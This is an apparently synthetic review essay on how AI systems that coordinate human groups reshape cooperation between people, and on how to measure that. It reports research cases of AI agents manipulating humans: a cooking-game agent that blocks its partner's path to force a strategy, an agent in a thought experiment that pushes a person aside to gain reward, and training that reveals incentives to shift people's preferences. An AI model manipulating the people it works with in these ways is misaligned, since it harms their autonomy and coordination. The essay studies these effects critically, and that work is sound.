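# How AI systems that coordinate groups change the way people work with each other, and how to measure it

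## Coordinating systems and their side effects

Some AI systems work with a group of people instead of a single user. They play as a member of a team, prompt discussion, hand out tasks or resources, or suggest who should work with whom. Their designers usually judge them by what the group achieves. But a system that improves a group's results may also change how its members talk, divide work, ask each other for help and cooperate. These changes are easy to miss unless someone sets out to measure them.

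Suppose two people play a cooking game in a shared on-screen kitchen, where they put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, fetch a dish and serve it. After a few rounds, a machine joins them as a third player, and all three get the same score. The score goes up, but the two people, who used to pass onions and dishes to each other, now each work only with the machine. Did the machine cause this change, and does it matter?

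The game is real, but the drop in passing is invented. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) tested the game with ten teams, each with two people and one machine. They had trained the machine with an extra reward for moving the team's play towards that of high-scoring teams. In one of three kitchen layouts, teams scored 479.1 on average with this machine, compared with 435.1 and 423.0 with two machines trained without that reward. Sheng and Paleja did not report how often the two humans passed things to each other, but they warn that systems like theirs "may also shape human behavior in unintended ways".

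To show that the machine caused the change, researchers need a *baseline*, which is what the same people would have done without the machine or with a different one. People change their habits with practice anyway, and a third body in a narrow kitchen blocks routes however its designers trained it. Comparing with no machine measures the effect of adding one, while comparing with a different machine measures the effect of choosing one over the other. Each of Sheng and Paleja's teams worked with all three machines in random order, so a consistent difference in passing between machines would suggest that the machines caused it. But all nine scored games included a machine, so the experiment could not show what the pair would have done alone.

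Whether the change matters is partly a judgement about what passing was for. If the machine relays onions faster, the pair may lose nothing during the game. They lose something if the machine breaks down and they are out of the habit of passing, or if passing was how each kept track of what the other was doing. Handoffs are also not good in themselves. Sheng and Paleja gave all-machine teams of three a bonus for every handoff and observed that some teams could get stuck swapping items back and forth. In one layout, the average score was 48.0 with the bonus and 105.1 without it.

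### Four forms of coordinating system

*The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (Malone and Crowston, 1994) defines coordination as "managing dependencies between activities". In the kitchen, nobody can cook until somebody has brought onions, two players may want the same pot, and someone has to fetch the dishes. *Human-human coordination* is the part of coordination that happens between people, apart from their dealings with the machine. It covers how they inform, answer, help and rely on each other, and how they divide work.

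A *coordinating system* is an AI system whose actions, messages or assignments affect how several people fit their work together. *Steering* means acting to move a group towards one pattern of coordination rather than another. A system can steer without words. For example, a machine that waits at the counter until someone hands it an onion can lead two people to work as an assembly line. The most useful way to classify coordinating systems is by what they control.

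A *teammate* controls only its own moves and steers the others by making some responses easier or more rewarding for them. Sheng and Paleja tested a machine teammate in a kitchen game. They banned talking during play, so the humans had to infer the machine's intentions, and each other's, from actions alone.

A *facilitator* steers a group by speaking. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied one in daily use, Team Agent, which Google put into more than 20 of its own teams over five months. Team Agent sits in a team's chat, documents and bug tracker, where it answers when someone tags it and sometimes speaks up unprompted. In a channel of 1,500 people, it nudged two users who were monopolising the conversation to move to a side thread, which one participant thought it had done very nicely. The paper groups Team Agent with commercial products such as Claude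 Tag, Grok Bot and Slackbot.

An *allocator* assigns tasks or resources. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested one in a game where players receive shares of a common pool and decide whether to pay back with interest or keep the proceeds. They trained the allocator by trial and error on simulated players to maximise the players' total return. It learned to adjust how much it gave out according to the size of the pool, and to temporarily give less to players who kept everything. Human groups ended up with a larger surplus under this allocator than under the simpler rules used for comparison.

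A *planner* recommends which links between people to make or break. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) connected people in networks of 16. Each round, a player could cooperate by paying 0.05 per neighbour to give every neighbour 0.1, or keep the money. The planner based its recommendations on these choices. In the 13 groups with a planner (208 people), 77.7% of choices in the final round were cooperative, compared with 42.8% in groups whose network never changed.

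Koster and colleagues also call their system a "social planner", but it controls resources, which makes it an allocator in the sense used here. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) similarly distinguishes interventions that change network connections from those that set allocation rules. The distinction matters because people can refuse some kinds of steering but not others. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) apply a psychological scheme to AI. The scheme separates managing others, which carries authority, from advising them, which does not. McKee's planner advises, since players can reject any recommendation, whereas Koster's players can only react to the share they are given.

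Real products mix these forms. Team Agent is mainly a facilitator, but it can also reprioritize bugs and tag people in them, which is an allocator's work. In one team, it tagged the vice-president in 16 engineering bugs.

### Unintended effects, spillovers and carry-over

An *unintended effect* is a change in behaviour that is not part of the system's objective. Such a change can be good or bad.

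McKee's planner produced a side effect that looks mostly good. Its training objective combined the players' capital with the quality of its recommendations, and did not specify how to treat people who refuse to cooperate. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis had raised cooperation by distancing people from non-cooperators. McKee's planner learned a gentler approach, moving non-cooperators to the edge of the network, into small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators. Wealth was spread more evenly than under the other strategies. However, refusing to cooperate never earned less on average than cooperating, which surprised McKee and colleagues and might well annoy players who had cooperated throughout.

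One Team Agent user described an unintended harm, which they called a "bystander effect". When someone posts a problem in the team chat and the agent reacts, colleagues take the reaction as a sign that the matter is in hand, and nobody replies. In the user's words, "people don't actually say anything now because they assume someone is handling it". This is one account among 17 interviews, with no count of replies before and after the agent arrived. It is enough to show that the effect is plausible, but not to estimate how common it is.

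The silence in the chat is also a *spillover*, meaning an effect of the machine on how people deal with each other, or on people who do not use it. A spillover can be intended, as when McKee's planner gets players to cooperate with each other. Some unintended effects may not be spillovers. When an agent clutters a document with mistaken comments, as Team Agent did, the effect may involve only the agent and the person who cleans up.

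*Carry-over* is a spillover that remains after the machine is removed. Team Agent would have carry-over if colleagues had got used to leaving questions alone and continued to do so after it left the chat, but not if they went back to answering each other the next day. Interviews about life with the agent are a poor way to measure this, so someone would have to switch it off and count the colleagues' replies to each other. In the kitchen, the same test would be to take the machine away and watch whether the two people start passing onions again.

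### Three kinds of evidence

Research on AI in groups uses the word "team" loosely. Hughes and Habli reviewed 53 papers on human-AI teams, sorted them into five types of team, and questioned whether findings carry over from one type to another. According to Qadri and colleagues' summary of the review, nearly half of that literature concerns one person giving instructions to one AI, which involves no coordination between people for the AI to change.

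A study's contribution here depends on what its AI was doing. Studies of *systems built to steer*, which include all four examples above, bear on the question directly, but they isolate the effect of steering only with the right comparison. Cooperation under McKee's planner was 35 percentage points higher than in a fixed network, but only about 21 points higher than under a planner that suggested links at random, where groups finished at 57.0%. Some of the 35-point difference presumably comes from letting people change their connections at all, regardless of which links the planner suggests. Studies of steering also tend to be either controlled or realistic. The McKee and Koster studies used paid or simulated games with clear comparisons, while Team Agent worked among real colleagues with shared histories and had no comparison group.

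In other studies the *AI is present in a group without steering it*, as with the two rival machines in Sheng and Paleja's kitchen. Their designers trained them to cope with a wide variety of partners, and did not reward them for moving the team towards any particular way of playing. If two people pass less when such a machine joins, its mere presence is enough to explain the drop. This evidence is a useful baseline for the effect of having a machine around at all, but we cannot use it to measure what steering adds. The distinction is not always clear in practice, because a machine that never gives way at the counter will shape what people do, whether or not anyone trained it to.

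The third kind is *AI that individuals use privately*, where each person has their own assistant and the group has none. Driver assistance, for example, is meant to keep one car safe, but *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) found that it can also alter reciprocity between drivers. Automatic braking and automatic steering had different effects, and the researchers suggest that the difference depends on whether the assistance supports a person's own decisions or replaces them. They also warn that machine involvement could unintentionally suppress useful social norms. A follow-up, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), compared driving with and without automatic steering among 120 pairs of people who drove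 either remote-controlled robot cars or virtual ones. It concluded that realism increases reciprocity between people, but that this effect gives way to egocentrism when AI assists them.

These driving experiments are good evidence that an AI can change how people treat each other without having a group objective. This is a reason to look for spillovers from coordinating systems, but it is weak evidence about the size or even the direction of those spillovers, because a system that observes the whole group could in principle protect the norms that an individual's assistant erodes.

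### Why a higher team score is not enough

A team's score can rise even if its members aren't coordinating better, because the score combines everything that everyone did, including the machine. It also doesn't show who depended on whom.

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) measured this with the same cooking game. They counted how often one player's action made a later action by the other player possible, such as leaving an onion on the counter for the other to pick up. They classed an occasion as constructive only if the item helped complete the task and had not just gone round in a loop. Two AI players, each paired with a copy of itself, both scored 120, but one pair averaged 10.23 constructive occasions per game and the other averaged 1.82.

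When machines played with people, the correlation between score and constructive occasions was 0.81 in a layout where neither player could finish a soup alone, but only 0.19 in a layout where one player could do everything. People can also make up for a partner who contributes little, so a team with a bad teammate can still score well.

All of these teams had two members, so the figures describe coordination between a human and a machine, or between two machines. Adding a second human makes the score even harder to interpret. Even when the task forces players to rely on each other, the two people may deal only with the machine and never with each other. Sheng and Paleja's gain of 44 points over the better of the two rival machines would look the same whether the humans passed more to each other, the humans passed less, or the machine did more of the cooking. They have released recordings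 of all 90 three-player games, so other researchers could count the passes between the humans.

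## How a reward for team performance makes a machine influence people

A machine that learns by trial and error learns to repeat whatever earned it a high *reward*, a number its designers calculate from what happens. If the reward is the team's score, the machine can learn to influence its teammates even though nobody asked it to. Suppose a person fetches dishes sooner when the machine stands by the onions, so the team serves more soup. Standing by the onions then earns more reward, and the machine learns to do it more often.

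In practice, machines learn this slowly from the score alone. Teams rarely serve any soup early in training, and when they do, the points don't show which earlier action made the difference. Machines often learn something simpler. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Munje and colleagues, 2024) found that leading training methods for the cooking game produced machines that kept their own work separate from the human's. Sheng and Paleja found that, in a three-player kitchen, two standard methods scored 63% and 68% below a simple hand-written routine in which players pass items down a line. Some researchers have therefore also rewarded machines for influence itself.

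### Rewards for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded simulated agents for affecting what other agents did. The agents collected apples in games where selfish play pays in the short run but leaves the group worse off. If agent *k* takes action $a^k$, and agent *j* then acts on what it sees, $s^j$, the reward to *k* for influencing *j* is

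$$D_{KL}\left[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\;\|\;p(a^j \mid s^j)\,\right]$$

Here $p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)$ gives the probabilities of *j*'s next actions given what *k* did, while $p(a^j \mid s^j)$ averages those probabilities over everything *k* might have done. $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. It is zero when *k*'s choice makes no difference to *j*.

Groups with this reward collected more apples in both games. One agent learned to move only when it was chasing an apple, so another agent could infer from that movement that there was an apple outside its own view. But the formula measures only the size of a change in behaviour, so an agent can also earn the reward by getting in others' way. Jaques and colleagues acknowledged this, and thought messages were safer than actions because a listener can ignore a useless message.

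Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained machines on recordings of pairs of humans playing the cooking game, then tested them with ten people rather than simulated agents. The machines could combine pieces of different games into tricks that nobody in the recordings had used. In some recordings a player put a plate down on a counter, and in others a player picked up a nearby plate. From these, a machine learned to leave a plate beside its partner, who then dropped an onion and served the soup.

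Another machine earned double points for soups made only of tomatoes. It blocked its partner's way to the onions until the partner turned to the tomatoes, then went back to its own work. According to Science News' *AI learned how to sway humans by watching a cooperative cooking game*, it did this repeatedly until people left the onions alone. To check whether the extra points came from changing people's behavior, Hong and colleagues also paired their machines with a scripted partner that always picked up onions. With this partner, the machine that had done best with people did about as well as the others. This check is easy to run and would be worth repeating for any machine whose designers say it improves its teammates.

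Researchers also design machines that influence people for purposes other than a higher score. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes robots that choose actions to lead people into situations where the people's behaviour reveals their goals.

All of these studies with people involved one person at a time, so there was no coordination between people for the machine to disturb. Once a second person joins the team, the machine could disturb how the two coordinate with each other.

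### Influence-Based Team Steering

Sheng and Paleja call their method Influence-Based Team Steering. Its three stages all take place in simulation, before the machine interacts with a person.

They begin by creating a pool of five simulated teams. Besides the game's own points, each agent earns a small reward for acting differently from its counterparts in the other teams, so that the pool covers several styles of play. It also earns a reward for influence. To calculate this, the training program picks out the action that would change the kitchen most at that moment, judging by where the players and objects are and who is holding what. It then predicts in two ways whether a teammate *j* will take that action within the next four steps. The prediction $\omega_j$ uses only the current situation, while $q_{ij}$ also uses what agent *i* has just done. Agent *i* earns the difference if its action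 raised the predicted chance, and nothing if its action lowered it. The full reward is the average over all the other agents in the team:

$$\text{influence reward}_i = \underset{j \neq i}{\text{mean}}\ \max\left(0,\ q_{ij} - \omega_j\right)$$

Suppose an agent puts an onion on a counter. This raises the chance that one teammate follows up from 0.3 to 0.5, and lowers the other teammate's chance from 0.4 to 0.3. The agent earns the average of 0.2 and 0, which is 0.1. It gains from drawing one teammate in and loses nothing by leaving the other out. (Real values are far smaller, typically around 0.001, and Sheng and Paleja multiply them by five.)

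This reward is narrower than the one in the apple games, which an agent could earn through any change in behaviour. It also seems to work, at least among simulated agents. In the three-player kitchen mentioned above, it raised the average score from 105.1 to 155.5. In a simulated football game, agents trained with it passed more and scored in seven of ten episodes, compared with one in ten without it. A four-step window gave a 31.7% higher score than a one-step window, since teammates need time to walk over and respond, but extending the window to seven steps lowered the score by about a third. Sheng and Paleja suggest that a long window gives agents credit for things their teammates would have done anyway.

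Next they train a predictor to recognise the five teams. Its input is the last 20 steps of play, including where each player is, which way they face, what they hold and what they do. For each team *m* in the pool, it outputs a probability $p(m)$ that the current play came from that team.

The final stage adds the steering reward. Each reference team gets a quality score $S(m)$ between 0 and 1, based on how many points it earned. The estimated quality of the current play is

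$$Q = \sum_m p(m)\,S(m)$$

and the steering reward compares this estimate with the estimate ten steps later:

$$r = \max\left(Q_{\text{later}} - Q_{\text{now}},\ 0\right)$$

The machine's reward is the game's points plus half of this amount. It trains in one seat of the kitchen while simulated partners from the pool fill the others. Sheng and Paleja repeat this for every seat, then train a single machine to imitate the resulting machines. This single machine then plays with people. It no longer receives a reward, but it still uses the predictor's summary of recent play to choose its actions.

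### A worked example

Take three reference teams with qualities 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. At first, the predictor matches the current play to them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The estimated quality is

$$Q_{\text{now}} = 0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.48$$

Ten steps later, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so

$$Q_{\text{later}} = 0.2 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1.0 = 0.72$$

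The steering reward is 0.72 − 0.48 = 0.24.

If this were applied to a game with two people and a machine, the reward could be 0.24 whether the people started helping each other more or stopped helping each other. Suppose the best reference team works as an assembly line, and the two players in the humans' seats pass onions to each other. As the people start to play like this team, they help each other more. But if the player in the machine's seat carries everything between those two players, they never deal with each other, and people who start to play like that team stop helping each other.

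The predictor detects passing because it tracks who holds what and where. But the formula gives help between people no value of its own, and passing counts only as a sign of resemblance to one team or another. The formula rewards more passing if the highest-scoring team passes a lot, and less passing if that team passes little.

The formula also never penalises a decline. If play swings between 0.48 and 0.72, the machine can earn 0.24 on every rise and lose nothing on each fall. Sheng and Paleja chose this form to keep training stable, and the game's own points presumably discourage needless swings. Still, a machine that breaks up a good routine between two people and then restores it could earn more steering reward than one that leaves the routine alone.

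An obvious fix would be to reward handoffs directly, as Sheng and Paleja did with their handoff bonus for simulated teams. They compared it with the influence reward and with the game's points alone, running each version 12 times in two three-player kitchens, with these average scores:

| Kitchen | Game points only | Handoff bonus | Influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 105.1 | 48.0 | 155.5 |
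| Asymmetric Advantages | 176.7 | 107.7 | 195.6 |

The handoff bonus lowered the score in both kitchens. Results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 47.7 and 80.5, probably because some teams got stuck swapping items while others largely ignored the bonus. Handoffs were a *proxy* for coordination, something easier to measure that usually goes along with it, and training broke that link. A better proxy might stay reliable for longer. For instance, Biswas and colleagues' count of constructive occasions excludes items that are only passed around in a loop, but they used it to measure teams, not to train them.

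### What the human study tested

Sheng and Paleja's study had 30 participants, twenty in the ten two-person teams and ten who each played alone with a machine. Everyone played in three kitchens with the steering machine and the two machines it was compared with, MEP and GAMMA. Each game lasted 400 steps and waited for every player before each step, so the machines couldn't gain an advantage from speed.

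The table gives the average scores of the steering machine, MEP and GAMMA, in that order, wherever the steering machine did significantly better.

| Kitchen | One person and a machine | Two people and a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination (no player can finish a soup alone) | No significant gain | 479.1, 435.1, 423.0 |
| Pipeline (onions need several moves to reach a pot) | 251.4, 217.0, 173.7 | No significant gain |
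| Asymmetric Advantages (players have unequal access to supplies) | No significant gain | No significant gain |

So the steering machine had a significant advantage in only two of the six combinations, though in both it beat both rivals. In the Pipeline kitchen, all ten participants must have scored higher with the steering machine than with GAMMA, because the corrected p-value was 0.0039, the lowest possible for a two-sided test of this kind with ten pairs of scores. In the other four combinations, the study could easily have missed a modest gain, because each comparison had only ten participants or teams. Steering may also add little where one player can do most of the work. In simulation, two agents trained by playing with copies of themselves did better in Asymmetric Advantages (800.9) than agents trained with the steering method (775.7).

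The study does not show that the steering reward caused even the clear gains, because the steering machine also differed from the other machines in other ways, including the pool of teams it trained with and its use of the predictor. To isolate the effect of the steering reward, the study would have needed a fourth machine trained like the steering machine in every way except for that reward.

The study has larger gaps on coordination between people, since it had no all-human games and its main outcome was the team's score. But after playing with each machine, participants also rated their human teammate in a questionnaire, including on how fluently they worked together and whether the teammate was trustworthy. If people rated each other lower after playing with one machine than with another, that would suggest a spillover. Sheng and Paleja used these ratings only as a baseline for judging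 the machines, which people trusted less than they trusted each other.

Sheng and Paleja acknowledge the risk. They write that a machine in a larger team must adapt to individuals "while also preserving the coordination already emerging among human teammates". In their closing statement, they warn that a poorly aligned machine could disrupt that coordination, or encourage habits that are efficient but that some team members don't want. They recommend testing such systems against people's preferences before using them in real settings. But neither their reward nor their main outcome would detect such a disruption.

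### When an objective gives a reason to change people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a way to distinguish the changes in people that an objective encourages from those that are side effects. The method uses a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. If a path runs from the machine's action, through some feature of the world, to the reward, the machine can have an *incentive* to control that feature. If the action affects the feature but the feature doesn't affect the reward, the change is a side effect.

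In the kitchen, the machine's actions affect how much the two people pass to each other, which in turn affects the score. This gives the machine an incentive to change how much they pass, even if its only reward is the game's points. The steering reward adds a second incentive, because it depends on the match with the reference teams. Neither reward depends on whether the two people still help each other after the session, so if playing with the machine makes them less helpful to each other the next day, that is a by-product.

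An incentive in the diagram may not show up in the machine's behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve performance, *revealed* if the training method would lead a capable learner to that behaviour, and *pursued* if the machine actually behaves that way. For example, a machine could change a person's habits early in a game to improve its performance later, so that incentive is present. But Sheng and Paleja's machine trained with simulated partners that reacted to the situation and never learned, so it could not discover that habits can change. The machine that blocked the onions had learned from recordings of real people, whose strategies did shift during a game, and it made use of those shifts.

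The training method can reveal such an incentive even if the designers don't change the objective. Krueger and colleagues showed this with an agent that played a simple game against its own past self. Defecting gained it half a point immediately, while cooperating gained it a full point in the next round. They trained the agent to maximise only its reward in the current round, so it should have defected, and with the simplest training method it did. They then added an outer loop that trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Agents often learned to cooperate, because the loop favoured those whose cooperation had raised their reward in the next round.

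Here, cooperation meant that the agents had learned to shape their future circumstances, even though their designers had tried to prevent it. The same could happen with a team assistant. Suppose a company trains each version only to make its next suggestion useful, but tries out ten versions, keeps those whose teams perform best and builds the next ten from them. This process favours versions that change people in any lasting way that raises team performance, including ways that nobody at the company has thought about.

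By-products can be just as harmful as changes that the reward encourages. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies a simulated assistant that serves one user while a bystander shares the same space. Helping the user can leave the bystander with fewer options, even though this doesn't increase the assistant's reward. Team members whom the objective leaves out are in the same position as the bystander. The distinction between incentives and by-products matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because removing an incentive doesn't prevent a by-product.

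### Remedies in the training objective

One remedy is to penalise a system for changing people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) developed such a penalty for systems that choose what people see online. They first train a model on users' past choices to predict how a new system would change their preferences. They then compare the predicted change with a "natural" one, approximated by how preferences would change if the system recommended items at random. In simulation, a system trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on their measure than one trained for immediate engagement, which scored 40% worse than one trained with the penalty.

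The equivalent for the kitchen would be to penalise the machine when two people coordinate differently from how they would without it. Designers would need the all-human games that the steering study left out to learn how people coordinate without the machine. The penalty would also discourage good changes. If two people who had ignored each other learned to work together, the machine would be penalised as much as if two people had gradually stopped working together. The recommender study describes a similar drawback, since its list of safe changes is bound to be incomplete and the penalty will hit some harmless systems.

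Farquhar and colleagues instead propose giving the machine no credit for reward it gains by influencing a person. In their example, a machine is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person standing next to a river is blocking the short path. Ordinary training teaches the machine to push the person into the river and collect the 10 points. Under the proposed objective, the machine evaluates every plan as if the person had stayed on the short path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the machine has no incentive to do it and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the machine takes the short path, because it can still respond to changes in the person's position.

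For a team, designers could calculate the reward as if the two people had kept passing to each other at their usual rate. The machine would then get no credit for points that it gained by changing this rate, but it could still adapt if the people changed the rate themselves. The calculation requires an estimate of what the people would have done otherwise. Experiments cannot provide this estimate beyond a single step without further assumptions, so designers would have to simulate the people.

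The bigger limitation is that unintended side effects remain. In a simulated recommender, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random, because the simulated users always grew more interested in whatever they saw. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that their method makes a system safe only if what it protects is *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. Coordination between people is probably not stable in this sense. For example, when Team Agent reacted to a question, colleagues stopped answering, even though nobody had rewarded it for silencing them.

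Krueger and colleagues tested another way to hide the incentive. They moved each learner to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any change it made. A company could similarly rotate assistants between teams during training. The technique worked in their simplest tests but failed in their simulated recommender. When Farquhar and colleagues tried it in the same simulation, it slowed the drift at first but led to more drift in the end.

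All of these remedies require someone to decide which changes in people are bad, and people's own views may change along with their behaviour. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. Showing him the first one loses 100 points by his current standards, and each later one gains 100 points by his new standards. A system that maximises his score by the standards he holds at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. A system that sticks to his original standards will leave him alone, but if he starts out as a believer, it will keep him one. The paper compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each one either risked unwanted influence or was so cautious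 that in many situations the best action was to do nothing. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) notes that many methods for aligning AI with human values still assume a single objective whose authority never changes.

A team can face Bob's problem too. After a month with an assistant that answers every question, colleagues may come to prefer that teammates not ask them questions. If designers go by the team's current preferences, they have no harm to fix, but the assistant has damaged something the team valued a month earlier.

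There is also a case against removing the incentive to influence people entirely. Jaques and colleagues argue that influence is probably necessary for coordination, since two agents can't carry an object together unless each affects what the other does. A machine with no incentive to affect its teammates may end up working separately from them, as the earlier machines did, and so give them less help. Hong and colleagues add that people often play badly because they lack information the machine has, and that the machine can then coach them. They call influence a "double-edged sword" because a machine with the wrong objective will coach people towards the wrong thing. Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They usually favour the former, because people should remain free to change their minds when they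 meet good arguments or evidence.

This is a good argument against banning all influence, but it doesn't justify rewarding every kind. Designers could reward a machine for getting a person to pick up a plate, but not for points gained because two people stopped helping each other. They could also favour influence that people can refuse. A person can ignore a plate on the counter, just as players could reject the recommendations of McKee's planner, but can't walk through a machine that is blocking the onions. Being able to refuse doesn't fully protect people, because after only an hour with a machine they may not yet know when to ignore it. But a machine rewarded only for the team's score gets the same reward for leaving a plate as for blocking the onions if both add the same number of points.

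## How people adapt to a machine partner

A machine changes how people coordinate only if at least one of them responds to it. Most experiments on this response involve one person and one machine, so they don't show how it affects the way people work with each other. People may follow the machine's lead, as they did when Hong and colleagues' machine blocked the onions until its partner gave up on them. They also learn how the machine behaves and plan around it. Some take advantage of a machine that cooperates, and some withhold information from it or mislead it.

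### Following a machine's lead and learning its habits

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, recruited more than 2,300 people to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly paired each person with another participant or an AI agent, and each pair had 40 minutes in a shared workspace with a chat panel. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It could chat, edit text, and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an ad. Ju and Aral did not tell participants whether their partner was an AI, but 94.5% of those with an AI partner guessed correctly afterwards.

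| Behaviour | People with an AI partner, compared with people who had a human partner |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 56% more |
| Share of messages about the task | 24% higher |
| Share of social and emotional messages | 19% lower |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
| Share of the text written by the partner | 58%, against 50% |

People with an AI partner did less of the writing and gave more instructions than people with a human partner. In human pairs, each person's share of the writing must average 50%, because one partner writes whatever the other doesn't. People with an AI partner also submitted 50% more ads per person. Raters preferred the text of these ads but liked the images less.

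People seem to have learned during the session what the agent was good at. After someone praised the agent's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points within a few minutes. Praise for a human partner was not followed by a similar rise.

In human pairs, a 10-point higher share of social and emotional messages was associated with about 0.4 more ads per person. With an AI partner, there was almost no relationship. These are correlations, and friendlier pairs may have differed in other ways. But if friendly talk does help people work together, someone who drops it with an AI partner would work less well with colleagues if they carried that habit over.

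The experiment compares a machine partner with a human one, and nobody worked alone, so it can't separate the effect of gaining a machine from the effect of losing a person. Ju and Aral also excluded 83 human pairs in which one partner dropped out, so the remaining human pairs may have been unusually committed. They had no equivalent exclusion for the agent, which never drops out.

A single session can't show how responses develop, either. In *Out of sync* (2026), Nixon, Choi and colleagues put an AI teammate called Alex Ivy into the group chats of 17 student teams for five weekly sessions. Forty-eight students took part in the research. The agent chose when to speak, but the software limited it to roughly 30% of the turns. In nine teams, it challenged quick agreement and raised views that nobody had considered. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to contribute and pointed out overlooked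 contributions, without judging anyone's ideas. A technical fault spoiled the third session, so Nixon and colleagues analysed the other four.

They followed three outcomes, which moved at different speeds:

- The students' language differed from the first session. They used more social words in replies to the supportive agent than in replies to the challenging one, and the gap did not grow. The evidence for this gap is weak (p = 0.095).
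- Their opinion of the agent changed from week to week. Within each team, students rated it more helpful in sessions where it wrote more. How much they had trusted AI beforehand did not predict their ratings.
- Their view of the team's collaboration changed slowly. Teams with the supportive agent began below the other teams and ended above them (p = 0.015), on questions about whether members built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements.

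The last of these outcomes concerns how people treat each other, so it could be a spillover. But it is hard to attribute to the supportive agent's help, because students rated that agent less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Teams that rated their agent less helpful also improved most on collaboration (r = 0.64). Nixon and colleagues suggest that the agent may have gradually engaged students, or that students may have bonded while coping with an agent they found useless. No teams worked without an agent, so we can't tell how much students improve simply by getting to know each other. Nixon and colleagues also revised both agents after the first session, so some of the later change may come from the new versions.

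A designer who had looked only at the helpfulness ratings, or only at the first week's collaboration scores, would have dropped the supportive agent.

### Liking a partner and performing well with it

Games in a shared workspace also show that people's opinion of a machine poorly predicts the team's results. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), a person and a machine caught moving targets for a joint score. The researchers wrote five versions of the machine. One, called Ignorant, went for the most valuable targets regardless of what the person was chasing. The other four made some allowance for the person, for example by keeping to a different area.

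When targets were scarce, teams with the Ignorant machine had the highest average score, but people chose it in only 20% of comparisons with another machine. The machine scored well by taking targets that its partner was already chasing, and the partner scored worse than with any other version. People tended to prefer machines whose scores were closer to their own and, when targets were scarce, machines that took their targets less often. Neither the person's score nor the machine's predicted which machine people preferred. People seem to want a real share of the work, even in a game where only the joint score counts.

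However, the conflict between score and preference was not severe. A version called Omit came close to the Ignorant machine's team score when targets were scarce and slightly, but not significantly, exceeded it when they were plentiful. People chose Omit in 65% and 62% of comparisons.

In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 68 people make burgers in a shared kitchen with an agent based on a language model. In some games, the agent tried to infer what its partner was thinking and adjusted its actions accordingly. People in those games felt that they and the agent understood each other better, but the team did not perform significantly better.

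People in this kitchen judged the agent mainly by its actions and often overlooked its messages. Reading and writing messages was a burden during a fast game, and teams that could send them in both directions did worse than teams with one-way messages or none. People may therefore learn what to expect from a coordinating system more effectively from its actions than from its explanations, at least when time is short.

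### Exploiting a machine that cooperates

People can exploit a machine once they learn that it is cooperative. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Algorithm exploitation* with games that people played once, for small sums of money, against either a person or an AI. In their Trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or pass the decision to the second player. The second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for the first player.

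In the other three games, both players choose at the same time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, a player who expects the other to cooperate earns more by not cooperating. In the Stag Hunt, that player earns less by not cooperating, but still earns more than the other player. The table shows the share of people who cooperated.

| Game | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
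| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% (not a significant difference) |

Neither distrust nor a wish to beat machines explains these gaps. Among second players in the Trust game, 79% had expected a human first player to cooperate and 83% had expected an AI to. They also knew, when they chose, that the first player had already trusted them. In the Stag Hunt, people could have beaten the AI and mostly didn't. They took advantage of the AI when they gained by it, and they reported feeling guilty when they exploited a person but not when they exploited an AI.

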